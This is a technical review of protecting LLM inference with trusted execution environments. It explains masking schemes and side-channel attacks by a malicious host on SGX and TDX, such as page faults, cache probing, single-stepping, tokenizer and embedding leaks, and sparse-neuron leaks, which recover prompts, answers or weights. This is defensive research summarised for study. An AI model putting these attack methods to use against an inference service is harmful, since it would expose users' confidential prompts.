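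In tests, Slalom ran on a desktop Core i7 processor and a Titan XP GPU. With masking and checking, the image model VGG16 ran 10.7 times faster than it did entirely inside the enclave, and a version of MobileNet ran 4.1 times faster. VGG16 takes about 500 megabytes of memory and the enclave had less than 128, so part of its gain came from avoiding paging. On a current server, the model would fit in the enclave, so the gain from using a GPU would have to come from faster arithmetic alone.

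### The cost of fresh masks

Computing Wr takes as many multiplications as computing Wx. Slalom only moves this work earlier, and the enclave cannot give it to the GPU without revealing the mask. Tramèr and Boneh consider the method viable when requests arrive irregularly and the enclave can prepare masks in between. A server that is always busy has no idle time for this, but it can prepare masks in large batches, which suits AMX.

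Storage is the other obstacle for a language model. The enclave can regenerate each mask from a short seed, but it has to store the corrections. In Llama 3 8B, the linear steps of each layer produce 43,008 numbers per token:

43,008 numbers × 32 layers × 4 bytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes per token

By calculation, masking every linear step in all the layers would use up about 24 gigabytes of corrections for a 4,000-token prompt with a 400-token answer, more than the model's weights take. The corrections can be stored encrypted on an ordinary disk, but the enclave has to load them fast enough to keep up with the GPU. Each model needs its own supply because the corrections depend on its weights.

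In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured the delay when an enclave computes fresh corrections during a request. They used an SGX server with an Nvidia A100 GPU and masked one matrix multiplication in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds. It took 3.61 seconds when the enclave built its masks from a small prepared set.

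### Why reusing masks fails

The faster version stores a few random vectors, typically ten, and the product of each with W. For every request, it adds the vectors in new random proportions to make a mask, then adds the stored products in the same proportions to get the correction. For LLaMA-3 8B, this reduces the memory needed for each layer from 224 MB to 0.7 MB and the time from 70 ms to 0.23 ms.

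The masks vary in only ten directions, although they look random. Similarly, noise that moves a point only horizontally doesn't hide its height, however strong the noise is. In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked data has 14,336 dimensions, so the masks leave 14,326 of them unprotected. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten masks can work out which directions they use and filter those directions out.

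Saini and colleagues applied this idea to a design like *TransLinkGuard* (2024), which protects a model's weights from the owner of the device that runs it. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights before delivery and keeps the secret order in a TEE. The GPU can multiply with the shuffled weights, but they are useless without the TEE. Masks hide the secret order while data passes between the TEE and the GPU. An attacker who can choose the TEE's inputs can filter out the masks and recover the order.

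A single-threaded program took about 6.2 minutes to attack one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and about 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. The attack works layer by layer until the whole model is unlocked. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B was as accurate as the original and generated 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 when protected. Using more stored vectors, or a random selection of them each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

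For weights, the result applies to designs like TransLinkGuard that reuse a fixed set of masks. Saini and colleagues argue that such designs need to reuse masks to run large models at a practical speed, but a version with fresh masks would resist the attack.

To check integrity, Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with known answers into the data they send to the GPU. Both build these tests from a fixed set of vectors, so an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Saini and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on simulations of the protocols. The attacks exploit the mathematics of the designs and would work even if the TEE itself had no flaws.

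The weight attack did not target prompts. By inference, the same algebra should apply to an SGX service that disguises users' data with a fixed set of masks, because nearly all of each intermediate result would reach the GPU unprotected. Slalom as published avoids this problem by using each mask only once, but its developers would also have to stop the host from restarting the enclave with an old seed, because that would reproduce the same masks.

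Hiding weights from a GPU has also proved difficult in other designs. ArrowCloak transforms the weights inside a TEE before exposing them to the GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it by exploiting low-rank structure, in which data varies in far fewer independent directions than its size suggests.

### Noise that suits a language model

SpliTEE keeps Slalom's procedure but changes the mask. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which have no fixed point at which they wrap around. SpliTEE therefore adds ordinary bell-curve noise and takes its size from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much an observer can learn about one item of data. The noise has this standard deviation:

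standard deviation = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the largest possible change in the masked data when one token replaces another, and ε sets the level of privacy. A smaller ε means more noise. Batan Arachchige and colleagues derived upper limits for Δ at each point where data leaves the TEE. After a normalisation step, for example:

Δ ≤ 2 × √d × ‖a‖₄

The number d is the width of the data, and ‖a‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the layer's learned scaling factors.

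The TEE later subtracts the noise's effect, so the noise changes the answer only through rounding. For example, a computer that keeps seven digits would store 54,321 + 1.234567 as 54,322.23. Subtracting 54,321 then leaves 1.23 instead of 1.234567. One multiplication in each layer would need so much noise that these rounding errors would ruin the answer, so SpliTEE does that multiplication inside the TEE.

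Batan Arachchige and colleagues ran SpliTEE on TDX, not SGX. They compared 100 answers of 200 tokens each with those of an unprotected GPU, and adapted Slalom's masking to the same model:

| Masking | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpliTEE, ε about 0.08 | 10% | 42.55% | 95.56% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.49% | 99.67% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
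| Adapted Slalom | 0% | 20.22% | 93.11% |

Slalom's poor result comes from the coarse 8-bit rounding in this adaptation, and finer rounding with a larger prime should reduce the loss. Saini and colleagues used a prime of about 2.1 billion for the masked step in LLaMA-3 8B, and the model scored the same on a mathematics test as it did without protection. But they masked only one multiplication per layer, so their result does not show that a fully masked model would be as accurate.

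SpliTEE was about twice as fast as running the whole model under TDX, but still 8.4 times slower than the unprotected GPU. With Qwen3 4B and 800-token answers, the average time per prompt fell from almost 83 seconds to at most 36. The noise itself added only 8–9%. SpliTEE was up to 43% faster than the adapted Slalom. The timings exclude preparing the masks, which takes as much arithmetic as before. An SGX version could exchange masked data with the GPU through ordinary memory, but nobody has measured its speed.

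### How well the noise hides a prompt

Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data that the GPU receives. They tested it on 500 prompts and measured the token overlap between each reconstruction and the original, using a score that combines precision and recall. The score was 70.30% without masks and fell to 15.91% with ε = 1, even when the attacker had trained on data with the same kind of noise. Two unrelated prompts from the test set scored 20.71% on average, so this attack recovered nothing useful with ε = 1.

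The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests. Each token of the prompt leaves the TEE in masked form three times in each of 28 layers, or 84 times in all. Under the rules of differential privacy, the combined parameter for one token at ε = 1 is then at least:

√84 × 1 ≈ 9.2

This parameter is roughly the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that each represent a different possible token. At a distance of 1, the curves overlap so much that an observer can barely tell them apart, while at 9.2 they hardly overlap at all. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their stated guarantee does not add up these repetitions, because doing so would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

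In practice, tokens differ much less than the worst case that sets the noise level. The reconstruction attack failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at 2,500. However, the attack used data from only one layer at a time. An attacker who combined all layers would have more information, so the experiment does not show how much noise a service needs.

SpliTEE also assumes that the GPU performs every calculation correctly, so a malicious host could alter a medication in the hospital's letter without being noticed. Slalom's exact check cannot be applied directly, because rounding makes even correctly computed floating-point results differ slightly. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) addresses the integrity of the attention step using a protected virtual machine and any GPU, and aims to reduce the data passed between them.

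### Changing the words themselves

Exchanging data with the GPU several times per layer takes time. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CMIF, which avoids this by keeping only the embedding layer in an SGX enclave on the user's machine. The enclave replaces some of the prompt's words with similar ones and sends the result to ordinary GPUs, which run the remaining layers without the enclave.

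CMIF treats the rarest 20% of tokens as sensitive and replaces each with one of the 30 closest alternatives, chosen with some randomness. By default, each remaining token has a 30% chance of being replaced in the same way. The enclave and token replacement together added 0.72 seconds (28.78%) for Llama 2 7B and 0.74 seconds (38.12%) for Llama 3 8B, compared with the same division of work without either.

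Unlike SpliTEE, CMIF never removes its noise, so the model answers a different prompt. The accuracy of BERT, a small language model, at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%, depending on the privacy setting. On a question-answering test, it fell from 90.6% to between 80.8% and 82.4%.

Those losses may be acceptable when a service sorts reviews, but a discharge letter depends on exact words. Drug names and diagnoses are often rare, so CMIF would tend to replace the words the letter has to get right. The GPU server would also receive the altered prompt and the whole answer in readable form, including any sensitive words the enclave had left unchanged.

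## What the host can observe: page faults, caches and single-stepping

Keeping the embedding lookup inside an enclave hides a prompt's words from the GPU, but the host can still observe how the enclave's program behaves. Encryption hides the values the program reads and writes, but not which addresses it uses, in what order, or how long each step takes. If any of these depend on the user's text, the host can use them to infer part of that text.

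### A lookup with a secret index

Suppose the hospital's enclave contains a table of 1,024 medicines, numbered from 0, with a 16-byte entry for each. The program reads the entry for the medicine in a clinician's prompt, number 617, and runs a few extra instructions if the entry marks a controlled drug. The table fills four memory pages of 256 entries each. Processors move data between memory and caches in 64-byte blocks called lines, so each line holds four entries.

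The host knows the program and the layout of the table because it loaded both. It does not know the number 617.

### Page faults

In a controlled-channel attack, the host provokes page faults to learn which pages the enclave uses. Here it marks the table's four pages as absent. When the program reads entry 617, the processor stops the thread and reports a fault on the third page. SGX clears the last 12 bits of the reported address, so the host learns the page but not the position within it. That still narrows the entry to medicines 512 to 767, a quarter of the table. The host then restores the page and resumes the program, which produces the same result but takes longer. This signal has no measurement noise, because the program cannot continue until the host handles the fault.

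Xu, Cui and Peinado introduced the method in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), before SGX processors were available. They ran a prototype of Haven, a system designed to run unmodified Windows programs in SGX enclaves, on an ordinary Intel processor. They reproduced what SGX would let the host control and see, and attacked three widely used programs.

The first was FreeType, which draws text on a screen. The program takes a different path through its code for each character's shape, so the number of faults on a few chosen pages identified the character. Xu and colleagues recovered the complete 39,719-word text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* from one run. They repeated the attack ten times and got an exact copy each time.

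Their second target, the spelling checker Hunspell, also looks up each word in a large table in memory, but each lookup touches several pages in turn, whereas a lookup in the medicine table touches one. The sequence of pages was unique for 75% of the words in Hunspell's dictionary. Xu and colleagues used a statistical model of English to choose among the remaining candidates, and recovered 88.8% of the book's words exactly and another 7.3% except for a prefix or suffix. A resolution of 4 kilobytes therefore protects a secret poorly when the secret determines a sequence of accesses across many pages.

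Page faults from the third program, which decodes JPEG images, revealed recognisable outlines of photographs. The decoder takes a shortcut for plain areas, so detailed areas cause more faults.

These faults slow the program down. Drawing 5 kilobytes of text took 0.52 seconds instead of 0.18, which Xu and colleagues think could pass for normal variation in a cloud service. Spell-checking the whole book took 25 times as long as usual, but still under three seconds.

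An enclave that only watches for suspicious page faults can miss a version of the attack that relies on page-table bits instead. The processor sets these bits when a program reads or writes a page. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) notes that SGX leaves them under the host's control and that researchers have used them in attacks.

### Caches

Caches reveal finer detail. A cache consists of sets, each with room for a few lines, and a line's address determines which set it can occupy. *CacheZoom* (2017), an attack on SGX, uses a method called Prime+Probe:

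1. The attacker fills a set with its own data.
2. The enclave runs. If it uses a line that belongs in that set, the processor evicts some of the attacker's data to make room.
3. The attacker reads its own data again and times the reads. A slow read means that the enclave used the set.

The attacker only ever reads its own memory, so neither SGX's access checks nor its encryption can stop this.

A typical first-level cache of 32 kilobytes has 64 sets, so the pattern of sets repeats every 4,096 bytes, or one page. Reading entry 617 disturbs the 27th set. Each of the table's four pages has one line that maps to that set, so the cache alone narrows the choice to 16 medicines. The page fault has already identified the third page, so the host can combine the two signals to narrow the choice to medicines 616 to 619.

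Cache measurements are noisier than page faults because any program on the core can evict the attacker's data. A malicious operating system can remove much of this noise. *Software Grand Exposure* (2017) describes how to reserve a core for the enclave and the attack code, and how to let the enclave run without interrupts that would disturb the cache.

*Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017) reports a Prime+Probe attack on the encryption program GnuPG running in an SGX enclave. The attack observed the last-level cache, which all the processor's cores share, and recovered a 403-bit private key from a single decryption with an error rate of 2.3%, or about nine wrong bits. Each cache set covered 16 kilobytes of memory because so many addresses competed for it, but the attacker had first worked out the physical address of the target code.

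### Branch prediction

At a branch, a program can take one of two paths. To save time, the processor guesses the path from what happened there before and starts work on it. It keeps the branch history in a small buffer, which early SGX processors did not clear when a program left an enclave.

Lee, Shih and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside SGX Enclaves with Branch Shadowing*, used the processor's branch history to infer which path an enclave's branch had taken on a sixth-generation Core desktop processor with SGX. They interrupted the enclave and ran a branch of their own whose address matched the enclave's branch in its lowest 31 bits. Because those bits matched, the processor predicted their branch from the enclave's history. Their branch always took the same path, so a correct prediction meant that the enclave's branch had taken that path too.

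Lee and colleagues compared three ways of timing the processor's guesses, with 10,000 measurements of each:

| Method | Correct guess (mean ± standard deviation) | Wrong guess (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's time counter | 94 ± 13 cycles | 121 ± 807 cycles |
| Intel Processor Trace | 60 ± 14 cycles | 91 ± 191 cycles |
| Last Branch Record | 26 ± 10 cycles | 35 ± 11 cycles |

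Measurements from the ordinary time counter vary too much to show the difference between right and wrong guesses. The Last Branch Record, a log meant for tuning software, records whether the processor guessed each two-way branch correctly, so the host doesn't need to time those branches. SGX keeps the enclave's branches out of this log, but Lee and colleagues needed only the entries for branches in their own code.

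For the medicine table, the host can use this method to find out whether the program ran the extra instructions for a controlled drug. If it did, and 617 is the only controlled drug among the four remaining candidates, the host has identified it.

The real targets included mbed TLS, an encryption library whose developers had added a dummy subtraction to its RSA code so that both outcomes of a secret-dependent test would take the same time. Lee and colleagues could tell the dummy subtraction from the real one. An attacker watching only page faults could not, because both call the same function. From LIBSVM, a machine-learning library, they learned which type of mathematical function a classifier used and, for one type, how many features its input had. These experiments used early SGX hardware, so they don't show whether the predictors in current Xeon servers leak in the same way.

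The processor's buffer held only 4,096 branches, and running a branch again could overwrite its history, so Lee and colleagues had to interrupt the enclave often. Their timer let the enclave run about 49 instructions at a time, or about five when they also turned off the core's caches.

### Single-stepping

*SGX-step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) reduced that interval to one instruction. The host sets a timer just before it resumes the enclave, aiming for the interrupt to arrive during the enclave's first instruction. An instruction normally finishes too quickly for this, so the host clears a bit in the page table that the processor must set again, which makes the instruction take much longer (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025, *AEX-NStep*).

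In the original tests, on benchmark enclaves that ran several hundred thousand instructions, over 97% of interrupts let the enclave complete exactly one instruction. The rest arrived before it had completed any. Later versions of the tool detect these early interrupts by checking the same page-table bit, so the host can count instructions without error.

Single-stepping lets the host observe events separately, although it does not reveal an address by itself. If a prompt names five medicines and the program looks them up in a quick loop, a cache probe after the loop shows the sets used by all the lookups together, without their order. A host that probes after every instruction gets a separate reading for each lookup, in the order of the prompt. It can also count instructions to detect the extra ones the program runs for a controlled drug, without using the branch predictor.

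In one attack that Constable and colleagues describe, researchers recovered a complete encryption key by counting how many times a loop ran in Intel's SGX development kit.

Intel responded with AEX-Notify, an optional feature that runs trusted code whenever an interrupted enclave resumes. This code loads whatever the next instruction needs into the caches, so the instruction finishes too quickly for a timer to hit it reliably. Dutly and colleagues showed that a host can still learn from counting interrupts. They ran an attack thread on the same core as the enclave, used it to detect when the protective code had finished, and turned off the caches to slow the enclave.

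One version of their attack averages many runs, so it works only if the secret stays the same. The other makes a long path through the code cause more interrupts than a short one, and this difference can show up in a single run. They used it to extract a digital-signature key from an SGX enclave with AEX-Notify switched on. The single-run version matters more for prompts, because a service processes each prompt only a few times. Both versions need two threads to share a core.

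### What another tenant can observe

Another tenant on the same machine has far fewer options than the host. It cannot edit the enclave's page tables, choose when to interrupt the enclave, or clear other programs off the enclave's core, so it must rely on shared hardware, mainly the caches. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado argue in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* that control over most physical resources puts the host in a much better position than an unprivileged attacker.

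An attacker can sometimes steal a key through the cache alone. All cores share the last-level cache, so the attacker does not have to run on the same core as the victim. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) cites a Prime+Probe attack on Amazon's EC2 cloud that recovered an RSA key from another customer's virtual machine. That machine was not an SGX enclave, but the same kind of attack should work against one, because enclaves use the shared cache like any other program.

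Prompts are harder for a tenant to recover than keys. According to Xu and colleagues, attackers without control of the system usually have to average out noise over many runs, so they have largely been limited to secrets that a program uses repeatedly. A server may use its key for every connection, but a clinician's prompt passes through each model only once or a few times. The hospital is therefore at greater risk from a malicious operator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, than from an ordinary tenant.

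A tenant can also use SGX to hide an attack from the host. *Malware Guard Extension* (2017) describes cache attacks launched from inside an enclave, where the operating system cannot inspect the attacking code. An honest operator may therefore struggle to identify which customer is spying on the others.

### How TDX limits the host

Intel designed TDX to give the host less control. The host cannot edit the page tables that map a protected virtual machine's memory, and must instead send requests to the TDX module, a trusted program signed by Intel. The host still needs to move memory around, so the module lets it block and unblock ranges of pages. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues mainly targeted the text that users send to language models. They blocked all the pages of interest at once. Each time the virtual machine accessed a blocked page, the processor returned control to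 the host and identified the page. The host then unblocked only that page and waited for the next access. In the medicine example, the host would again learn that the program had read the third page.

The TDX module is also designed to prevent single-stepping. Whenever the virtual machine stops, the module checks whether the machine has executed at least two instructions or run for at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's clock counter. If neither is true, the module treats the stop as a possible attack and runs the virtual machine for a random number of further instructions before returning control to the host.

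Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, defeated the time check by slowing the processor core down. The counter runs at a fixed rate, so a single instruction on a slow core could take more than 4,096 ticks. Intel fixed this in version 1.5.06 of the module. Wilke et al. also found that the protection leaks information, because each extra step leaves a trace in the cache, and the host can count the traces to learn how many instructions ran.

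Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *TDXploit*, got past the improved version. They used a protected virtual machine of their own to work out the internal state of the module's protection, which let them predict and steer what it did next. Their steps were more than 99.99% accurate, better than single-stepping without any protection in place, but each took 3.7 milliseconds. Stepping through a million instructions would take about an hour. An attacker would therefore probably single-step only a short, sensitive passage.

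They also found a gap in TDX's defences against cache attacks. The clflush instruction removes a line from the cache, and its running time depends on whether the line was there. The host cannot read a virtual machine's private memory, but it can run clflush on it. The timing gives information about a single line rather than a whole cache set, so in the medicine example it would point directly to entries 616 to 619.

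Rauscher and colleagues tested this on a version of AES encryption that, like the medicine program, reads a table at positions that depend on a secret. They recovered the full key from 8,986 encryptions. By adding single-stepping, they extracted from a single run the secret used to generate one-time login codes. These results apply to TDX. An SGX host already controls the page tables, so it does not need this workaround.

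### Who should prevent the leaks

Intel still expects programmers to prevent these leaks. In *TDXDown* (2024), a reply to Wilke and colleagues, Intel describes the protection against stepping as defence in depth, an extra layer behind the main safeguards, and points out that the attacks exploit existing weaknesses in the encryption software. Intel fixed the faulty time check but declined to stop the instruction counting, and referred developers to its programming guidance. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a reply to Hornetz and colleagues, likewise states that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following Intel's best practices.

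This advice is technically sound, because if the medicine program read every entry in the table and ran the same instructions each time, none of these channels would reveal the number 617. But fixing the hardware one channel at a time has repeatedly left another one open.

Hornetz and colleagues object that application developers lack "practical, general-purpose tools" to measure the leaks, let alone stop them. Constable and colleagues, several of whom work at Intel, acknowledge that code whose timing does not depend on secrets is hard to write at scale and has not spread much beyond cryptography. Xu and colleagues warned in 2015 that ordinary applications spread sensitive data much more widely than encryption programs do, so even finding all of it could take an exhaustive analysis. Compilers make the task harder because they can add branches to code that a programmer carefully balanced.

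Even specialists write code that leaks through side channels, which suggests that guidance alone is not enough. Wilke and colleagues found secret-dependent branches in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two encryption libraries whose developers know about side channels, and both projects had to change their code. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes a Prime+Probe attack on Intel's own provisioning enclave. The attack could have let Intel link signatures that the older attestation system was supposed to keep anonymous.

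## Recovering prompts from memory access patterns

A lookup in a table of medicines leaks information about the prompt because the address it reads depends on the prompt. A language model mostly does arithmetic that reads the same addresses for every prompt, but a few of its steps are lookups whose addresses also depend on the prompt. Researchers have used those steps to recover whole prompts from TDX virtual machines and from unprotected computers. The evidence from SGX itself is older and concerns images.

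### Image classifiers in SGX

Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) showed in *PRIVADO* that a host could tell what an encrypted picture depicted by watching the memory accesses of a neural network that classified it in an SGX enclave. The leak came from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Torch, the machine-learning library they used, overwrote only the negative numbers, so the memory accesses showed which neurons had a positive output.

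The attacker first uses the service as an ordinary customer, submitting pictures whose content they know. They record the memory accesses for each picture and reduce each record to a list of ones and zeros for the neurons in the last ReLU layer. They then train a simple statistical model to predict the kind of picture from its list. When another user submits an encrypted picture, the attacker records the accesses again and uses the model to guess what kind of picture it is.

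After training on 10,000 images, the attacker's model correctly classified 97% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 71% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The networks under attack classified 99% and 79% correctly, so the attacker learned almost as much about an image as the user who received the answer.

Grover and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which the attacker sees every address the program uses. They also give an example in which page faults alone reveal which branch the program took. The host limits the enclave to a single page of physical memory, so each move to another page causes a fault. In both collections the attacker had only ten classes to choose from, which is far easier than reconstructing a sentence.

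Most of the network leaked nothing about the input, because matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of the computation in many networks, performs the same operations on the same addresses whatever the values are. Language models also spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, and many of them no longer use ReLU. Llama 2, for example, uses a smooth function built on the sigmoid, and Grover and colleagues found that the sigmoid makes no input-dependent memory accesses. The leak they exploited is therefore probably absent from such a model, so an attacker has to find a different one.

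### Which steps depend on the text

A prompt passes through these steps on its way to an answer:

1. Tokenization searches a table for pieces of the prompt, and the entries that the program visits depend on the text.
2. The embedding lookup reads one row for each token, so the address identifies the token.
3. Attention and the feed-forward network, the two main parts of each layer, consist mostly of dense matrix multiplication, which reads every weight in the same order for any text. The amount of work still reveals the number of tokens.
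4. Some servers save time by skipping weights that a token does not need. The addresses then depend on the text again.
5. Detokenization uses another table to turn each new token number back into text.

During decode, the program also looks up the embedding of each token it produces. Embedding lookups and skipped weights can therefore expose the answer as well as the prompt.

### Embedding rows on unprotected computers

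*LAORAM* (2021) drew attention to the leak from embedding lookups. Two 2025 studies demonstrated attacks on language models that exploit this leak, both on computers without enclaves. In each, the attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the model. Programs that open the model file share a single copy in memory, so the attacker's program and the model use the same embedding table. The attacker removes a row of the table from the processor's caches, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the row again. A fast read means that the model used that row, and therefore that token, during the wait.

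In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) attacked Llama models on a machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Their program checked a chosen set of rows in rotation, and about 200 rows worked best. It missed most of the vocabulary if the set was too small, but if the set was too large, the model's other data pushed a row out of the cache before the program came back to it.

The attack recovered an average of 80–90% of an API key from a single answer in which the model repeated it. An API key is a random string that gives access to an online service. These keys use only a few kinds of characters, so a small set of tokens covers most of them. The last few characters took much longer to recover. The model had to repeat the key in 18 exchanges to reveal all of it when the program watched 200 tokens, and in nine when it watched 400.

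The researchers recovered up to 40% of the tokens in one plain-English answer. That figure gives little indication of how much private content an attacker could recover, because they chose which rows to watch by word frequency, and the most common words are ones such as "the" and "to". An attacker looking for a diagnosis would have to watch rarer tokens, which is feasible only with a short list of candidates.

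Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored cache signals for every token in the vocabulary and dealt with the resulting errors afterwards. The model generates its answer one token at a time at a steady pace, so a cache signal outside that rhythm is probably noise. They trained a language model to use this timing to clean up the recovered answer. The prompt was harder to recover because the server processes its tokens in parallel during prefill, which loses their order. Another language model used the recovered answer to put the prompt's tokens back in order.

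Across five models, the recovered text had an average character-level similarity to the original of 94.8% for answers and 82.7% for prompts. For prompts of around 200 tokens, the similarity was only 32–34%, because the number of possible token orders grows enormously with length. By the same reasoning, a hospital prompt of 4,000 tokens would be much harder to put in order.

Gao and colleagues also scored similarity of meaning, which averaged 98.0% for prompts. Much of that score came from the answer. In a separate test, a model given only the answer scored 91.5%, and one also given the prompt's cache data scored 96.9%. Answers often repeat the question, and an attacker who recovers an answer such as a discharge letter has little need for the prompt.

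Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten inference programs. It worked against all ten when the model ran on the CPU. When most of the computation ran on a GPU, it still worked against the nine that kept the embedding lookup on the CPU, but not against the tenth, which moved the lookup to the GPU.

Another tenant could not use this method against an SGX enclave, because enclaves do not share their protected memory with other programs. Gao and colleagues left attacks without shared memory to future work and expect such attacks to be harder, since each cache set would cover many embedding rows.

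### The tokenizer under TDX

Hornetz and colleagues attacked an earlier step, tokenization, in llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference program. The program ran in a virtual machine protected by TDX, and the host was the attacker.

For Llama 3.2, llama.cpp keeps 128,256 tokens in a hash table. A public formula assigns each piece of text to one of several thousand short lists, and the program goes down that list until it finds a match. For example, the token "Hello" comes second in its list, after "PAINT", so the program reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. A host that sees both accesses and knows the vocabulary can work out which token the program was looking for.

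Page accesses alone are too coarse to identify the entry directly, because each of the 2,175 pages holds about 59 tokens. After each page access, Hornetz and colleagues checked which 64-byte lines of that page the virtual machine had just loaded into the cache. If two tokens still matched, they used the other entries visited in the same search to choose between them, or a rule of thumb if it had visited no others.

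The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that are not in the final result. For a prompt that begins with "Please", it tries "Pl", "le", "ea" and other combinations before it produces whole tokens. It then looks up the final tokens in order, so the recording contains the complete text in readable stretches, surrounded by unused fragments. Hornetz and colleagues used a small commercial language model, GPT-5 nano, to extract the prompt from the recording.

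The host first has to find where the token entries are in the virtual machine's memory by sending its own prompts and observing which pages are accessed. This took about six hours in an unoptimised version. The resulting map stays valid until the inference program restarts, and while it is valid the host needs to observe each victim's prompt only once.

Hornetz and colleagues tested this last stage on 500 one-sentence questions, with the locations already known. They used a single-core virtual machine on a server with a Xeon 6 processor. The average similarity between the recovered and original text was 91.5% for Llama 3.2, with 287 prompts recovered perfectly. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, it was 94.2%, with 316 recovered perfectly. Similarity fell below 50% for 26 prompts with Llama and 14 with Gemma.

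Another experiment is closer to the hospital's case. The prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses and numbers, and a detail counted as recovered only if the raw recording contained it exactly. The host recovered the social security number in 90.8% of profiles with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma, and the complete payment card details in 79.2% and 93.6% respectively. Long items such as home addresses failed more often, sometimes because of a small error, such as a slash instead of the full stop after "Ave".

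Users would be unlikely to notice the attack. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

Both models were small, with about a billion parameters, but a larger model with the same tokenizer should be just as exposed because the attack does not involve the model's weights. A confidential GPU would not help either, since tokenization normally runs on the CPU. Detokenization probably leaks in a similar way, although Hornetz and colleagues did not test it.

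### Skipped neurons under TDX

Developers can rewrite the tokenizer and the embedding lookup as data-oblivious code. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the embedding lookup is already safe and reports another leak deeper in the model.

In the feed-forward part of each layer, every neuron's output multiplies that neuron's own set of weights. If the output is zero, those weights contribute nothing, so the server can save time by not reading them. The saving can be large in models that use ReLU or a similar activation function, where the average neuron is active for only 1.48–25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. But skipping weights this way means the server reads different weights for different tokens.

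In four of the five models that Jo and colleagues tested, each neuron's weights for this step take 8 kilobytes, or two pages. The host can therefore tell directly from page faults whether a neuron was active, without measuring the cache.

A host that watched every neuron would slow the service noticeably, so Jo and colleagues looked for the smallest useful set. In principle, 15 yes-or-no signals are enough to tell apart the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary:

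2¹⁵ = 32,768

Real neurons partly duplicate one another, so more are needed. The researchers picked the 100 first-layer neurons whose combined pattern varied most between tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text.

The attacker turns the patterns into words by running a copy of the same model. The copy ranks every possible next token by its probability given the text recovered so far. The attacker goes down the ranking and accepts the first token that would have activated the neurons shown in the memory access pattern. This method recovers the prompt and then the answer.

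Jo and colleagues ran the attack on PowerInfer, an inference program that skips inactive neurons, in a TDX virtual machine. They measured accuracy with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. When they monitored 100 neurons, the recovered prompts scored above 0.95 for all five models and all five text datasets, one of them medical. Monitoring up to 100 neurons slowed the service by 3.7–7.2%, while monitoring every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33–114%.

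The remaining errors are hard to spot because the method is biased toward likely words, so a wrong guess still reads naturally. With 40 neurons, the attack turned "19 April 1984" into "19 April 2001", and with 30 it replaced "November" with "September". An attacker could recover a fluent discharge letter without being able to tell which date or dose was wrong.

The attack requires the base model's weights, which are hard to get unless the model is public. It also assumes that each user has a separate virtual machine, so the host never has to tell two people's prompts apart. Finally, the server must skip neurons. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B produce few zeros on their own, so Jo and colleagues changed PowerInfer to discard the smaller half of the values in each layer. A server that runs these models in the usual way reads all the weights and is not vulnerable to this attack.

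Adapting a public model privately gave little protection. Jo and colleagues added adapters, small sets of extra weights that the attacker did not have. With 200 neurons, the score was still at least 0.98 for four of the five models. For the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was 0.91 with 400. Moving the most active half of the neurons to a GPU, where the host could not observe them, reduced the score for OPT-6.7B to 0.03, but three other models still leaked everything through 50 of the remaining neurons.

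Jo and colleagues warn that any optimisation that makes a server's behaviour depend on its input could cause similar leaks. They cite an attack on speculative decoding in which attackers used side channels to tell whether the main model had accepted the proposed tokens, and so learned information about the prompt.

### Expert selection

Mixture-of-experts models skip weights on a much larger scale. Each layer contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and chooses a few of them for every token. In Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, each of the 32 layers picks two of eight experts. There are 28 possible pairs, so one layer's choice can carry up to 4.8 bits of information:

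32 layers × 4.8 bits ≈ 154 bits per token

Identifying one of Mixtral's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits. The choices in different layers overlap a great deal, so together they carry much less than 154 bits of information, but that could still be more than enough to identify a token.

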